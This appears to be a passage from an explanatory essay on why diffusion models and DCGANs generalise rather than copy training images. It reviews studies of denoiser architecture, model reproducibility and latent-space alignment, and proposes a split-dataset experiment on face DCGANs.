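Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, object that a limited neighbourhood can't be the full explanation. They trained variants of one convolutional network on the same 1,000 celebrity faces. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it, made fairly realistic new faces. Shrinking it four times, which widens the neighbourhood, gave mostly copies, and shrinking it twice gave distorted faces. These results agree with Kamb and Ganguli. But two other changes also affected the faces without altering the size of the neighbourhood. Reducing the number of feature maps made the faces blurry, and changing how the network treats the image borders made it place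 features without regard to where they belong.

Levine and Weiss also trained networks without convolutions. One with a hidden layer of 1,000 numbers copied the 1,000 faces, but those with 500 or 100 numbers did not. A narrow layer can therefore prevent copying too. They conclude that a model succeeds only when the limits of its design happen to suit the images, since most ways of failing to copy give bad pictures.

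The patch account does not directly apply to a DCGAN, because its generator never receives a noisy picture to compare with patches. All parts of its image come from the same 100 numbers, so distant parts can in principle fit the same room layout. A DCGAN may still recombine learned parts, such as windows and beds. To test for this, someone could search the training photographs for close matches to each patch of a generated bedroom and count how many different photographs the matches come from.

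### Could a GAN be tested on separate halves?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave pairs of models the same 10,000 random inputs and counted how often a copy-detection network classified their outputs as alike. Different diffusion models trained on the same data often produced similar images, but the two kinds of GAN trained on CIFAR-10 did not. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that GANs fail to learn the underlying distribution.

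Two DCGANs that give different rooms for the same vector could still produce exactly the same rooms with the same frequency. Wang and colleagues point out that rotating a GAN's Gaussian latent space changes which vector produces which image but not the distribution of images. For a DCGAN with a uniform prior, reordering the 100 coordinates or flipping their signs has the same effect, and there are about $10^{188}$ ways to do it. In a diffusion model, by contrast, the starting noise has the same layout as the picture, and the data determine the direction in which each noisy picture should move.

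The comparison would first require aligning the latent spaces. Wang and colleagues suggest using the directions that change the image most, because these had fairly consistent meanings, such as face orientation, across different face GANs in earlier work. They leave the full analysis to future work.

Asperti and Tonelli (2022), in *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, had already tried a simpler kind of alignment. They found the latent vectors for 150 celebrity photographs in two models, using an extra network when the model was a GAN, and fitted a linear map from one latent space to the other. Applied to other faces, the map changed some details but largely preserved pose, colours and background, even between a plain GAN and a variational autoencoder. The models had learned much of the same structure, but they had trained on the same collection of faces, so the result can't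 show whether models trained on different photographs would share it too.

Combining the two methods would give a proper test for a DCGAN.

1. Remove near-duplicates from a large collection of faces and split the rest into two halves at random.
2. Train a DCGAN on each half.
3. Use latent recovery to find the second generator's closest match to several hundred of the first generator's images, and fit a map between the two sets of vectors.
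4. Apply the map to new vectors, and check whether the paired images are closer to each other than to any training photograph.

Faces would suit this experiment better than bedrooms, because the search for latent vectors worked on a face DCGAN and failed on a bedroom one. The paired images would also need to match more closely than images from a linear model fitted to each half, because the linear formula for diffusion models would not serve as a baseline.

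Two DCGANs trained on separate halves of the data might also agree partly because they make the same mistakes. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023) reports that a classifier trained to tell one DCGAN's images from real ones also worked well on images from independently trained DCGANs, and was almost perfect when trained on images from more than one generator. Only a comparison with held-out photographs could distinguish these shared mistakes from what the two DCGANs had learned about faces.
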